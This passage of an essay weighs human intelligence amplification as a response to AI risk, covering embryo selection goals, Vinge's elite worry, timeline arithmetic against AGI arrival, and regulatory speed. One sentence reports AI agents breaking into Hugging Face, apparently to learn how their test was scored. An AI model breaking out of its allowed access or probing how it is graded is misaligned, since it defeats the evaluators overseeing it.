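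Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes as TsviBT, works on human intelligence amplification. According to Doom Debates' *Former MIRI Researcher Solving AI Alignment by Engineering Smarter Human Babies* (2025), he spent seven years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and then co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project. His *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* sets a goal of many people seven standard deviations above average, or an IQ of 205. Only about one person in a trillion would reach that level naturally. Choosing among ten embryos adds a few IQ points, so the plan needs repeated selection or large-scale gene editing.

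*HIA and X-risk part 1* (TsviBT, 2025) defends human intelligence amplification (HIA) with a reversal test. Making everyone less intelligent would presumably not reduce the danger from AI, and it would be a strange coincidence if today's level of intelligence were exactly the best one, so raising it should reduce the danger. The paper also argues that developers would find it harder to justify taking risks with AI if millions of brilliant people were already curing diseases.

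His sequel, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, collects the objections he could think of. One objection to the reversal test is that today's level of intelligence may be the safest because institutions have adapted to people as they are. This is a good objection to sudden change but a weaker one to gradual change, because institutions can continue to adapt.

### Elites and evolved aggression

In 1993 Vinge worried that amplifying individuals "creates a rather sinister elite". He thought evolution had taught people to treat competition as deadly, even where losers can now copy or join the winners, and that a being built from scratch might be more benign. In 2005 he paraphrased the same argument from his friend Mike Gannis, that people carry millions of years of "bloody baggage" in their brains and machines need not.

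Vinge accepted the objection, apart from the joke. He suggested that governments and others should encourage public research on amplification, since nobody could ban secret military research on it, and that as many people as possible should benefit. TsviBT also favors wide access, because a technology that only a few people have can help them escape society's rules, while one that everybody has also helps the majority enforce them.

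Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, is less worried about genetically engineered people. He expects them to largely work within existing institutions and not try to overthrow them. Most very intelligent people do so now, but they live among many others who can match them, while the first few people with an IQ of 205 would have few equals.

If Anyone Builds It concedes that fear of a power grab is reasonable. It proposes starting with visibly altruistic people, enhancing them slowly and having them work in a well-designed institution. This conflicts with Vinge's second remedy, because selecting people for good motives creates an elite and is impossible if anyone may become superhuman. In his list of objections, TsviBT assumes open access, partly because he considers restrictions impractical and ethically fraught.

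Gannis's comparison with machines now looks weak. Developers trained language models on human writing, which contains plenty of deceit and violence, so the models aren't free of human history. AI can also cause harm without being aggressive. METR thought that the agents that broke into Hugging Face were mainly trying to understand how their test was scored. People's violent habits are a known danger that societies have long experience of restraining, whereas researchers are still finding out what they have to restrain in AI.

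### Time, and the risk of speeding up AI

The plan may take too long to finish before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. *FAQ* concedes that children would need at least 15 or 20 years to grow up, and that genetic enhancement is almost useless if AGI arrives within 15 years. Treating adults might not be quicker, because testing a treatment might take a year to produce a single result, whereas geneticists can learn from people who already exist.

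Estimates of how long the biology itself would take differ widely. In the discussion under *HIA and X-risk part 2*, one participant thought $200 million to $1 billion could make strong genetic enhancement technically possible within five or ten years. Another guessed that gains of even 20 to 30 IQ points were about 50 years away.

*FAQ* replies that even a late solution has value. Suppose that AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year if it hasn't already arrived. The chance that it still hasn't arrived is 13% after 40 years and 8% after 50. If AGI would otherwise be fatal and enhanced people would certainly prevent that, having the solution after 40 years instead of 50 would avert disaster in about 5% of cases. With a yearly chance of 10%, the figure would be about 1%.

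By the same arithmetic, stopping AI development matters more. If a stop cut the yearly chance of AGI from 5% to 1%, the chance of getting through 40 years without AGI would rise from 13% to 67%. *New cause area*, a 2026 appeal for work on enhancement, accordingly treats a pause as the top priority. Yudkowsky and Soares go further and say the plan can't run alongside AI development.

Unless AGI development is halted, enhancement could make matters worse. Suppose that at today's pace AGI is 30 years away and a solution to alignment is 40 years away. If smarter people doubled the speed of both, AGI would take 15 years and alignment 20. AGI would still come first, and the world would have 15 fewer years before it arrived.

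Enhancement might help alignment less than it helps AI development. TsviBT notes in the list that AI researchers can run many experiments at once and quickly see what works, while the hardest alignment problems may not appear until a dangerous system exists. Somewhat more intelligent people could therefore speed up AI, while alignment might have to wait for exceptionally intelligent ones. Bostrom also expected enhancement to bring machine intelligence sooner, but he thought it would be better, on balance, for more competent people to oversee the transition.

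More intelligent people might not be more careful. A commenter on TsviBT's list pointed out that millions of people should have an IQ above 145, yet almost none are doing anything about the risks of AI. Many may have other interests, or may have considered the danger and concluded it was exaggerated. TsviBT thinks smarter AI researchers would see where their work was leading, but he accepts that very intelligent people can deceive themselves.

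### Whether institutions can keep up

Better networks and institutions could help now, without the wait for enhanced children to grow up. In 2005 Vinge hoped that intelligence amplification and the Internet would let very large numbers of thoughtful people follow events and offer "safe counsel". When someone asked him in 2012 how a crowd would reduce the dangers of the other routes, he answered only that it could consider more possibilities and more remedies.

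Rapid progress in AI is difficult to regulate. If a government takes two years to pass a law and the length of the tasks AI can do doubles every four months, those tasks will be 64 times as long by the time the law takes effect. If the length doubles once a year, they will be four times as long. Extra intelligence might not speed up regulation much, because people often need time to explain a danger, absorb it and negotiate.

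Institutions can act quickly when they have planned their response in advance. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of a shop whose employee stops a thief as fast as any individual would, because the company has already decided what its staff should do. Governments could similarly agree now on test results that would oblige a developer to stop training a model. Networks could help by having many outsiders look for dangers that the tests miss. But no rule made in advance covers a danger nobody imagined, and people would still have to understand the test results.

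### What would change the ranking

A long slowdown in AI would do the most to change which route is fastest. If the length of tasks that models can complete stopped growing for five years even as developers added computing power, biological enhancement might have time to catch up. A halt to AI development that countries could verify would have a similar effect. An adult treatment that added 30 IQ points would matter more than better embryo selection, because the people treated could contribute to further progress within a few years. Networks of people would rank higher if they kept outperforming AI systems with the same budget on new kinds of problems as the AI improved.

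AI would look safer if researchers could examine a model, correctly predict how it would behave in situations unlike its training, and keep doing so as models became more capable. Enhancement would look safer if intelligence improved judgement about danger, which researchers could test without enhancing anyone. They could ask people with a wide range of IQs to forecast the harm from several new technologies, then wait to see who was right. If people with an IQ of 145 did no better than those with an IQ of 115, raising intelligence would be more likely to speed up AI than to make it safe.
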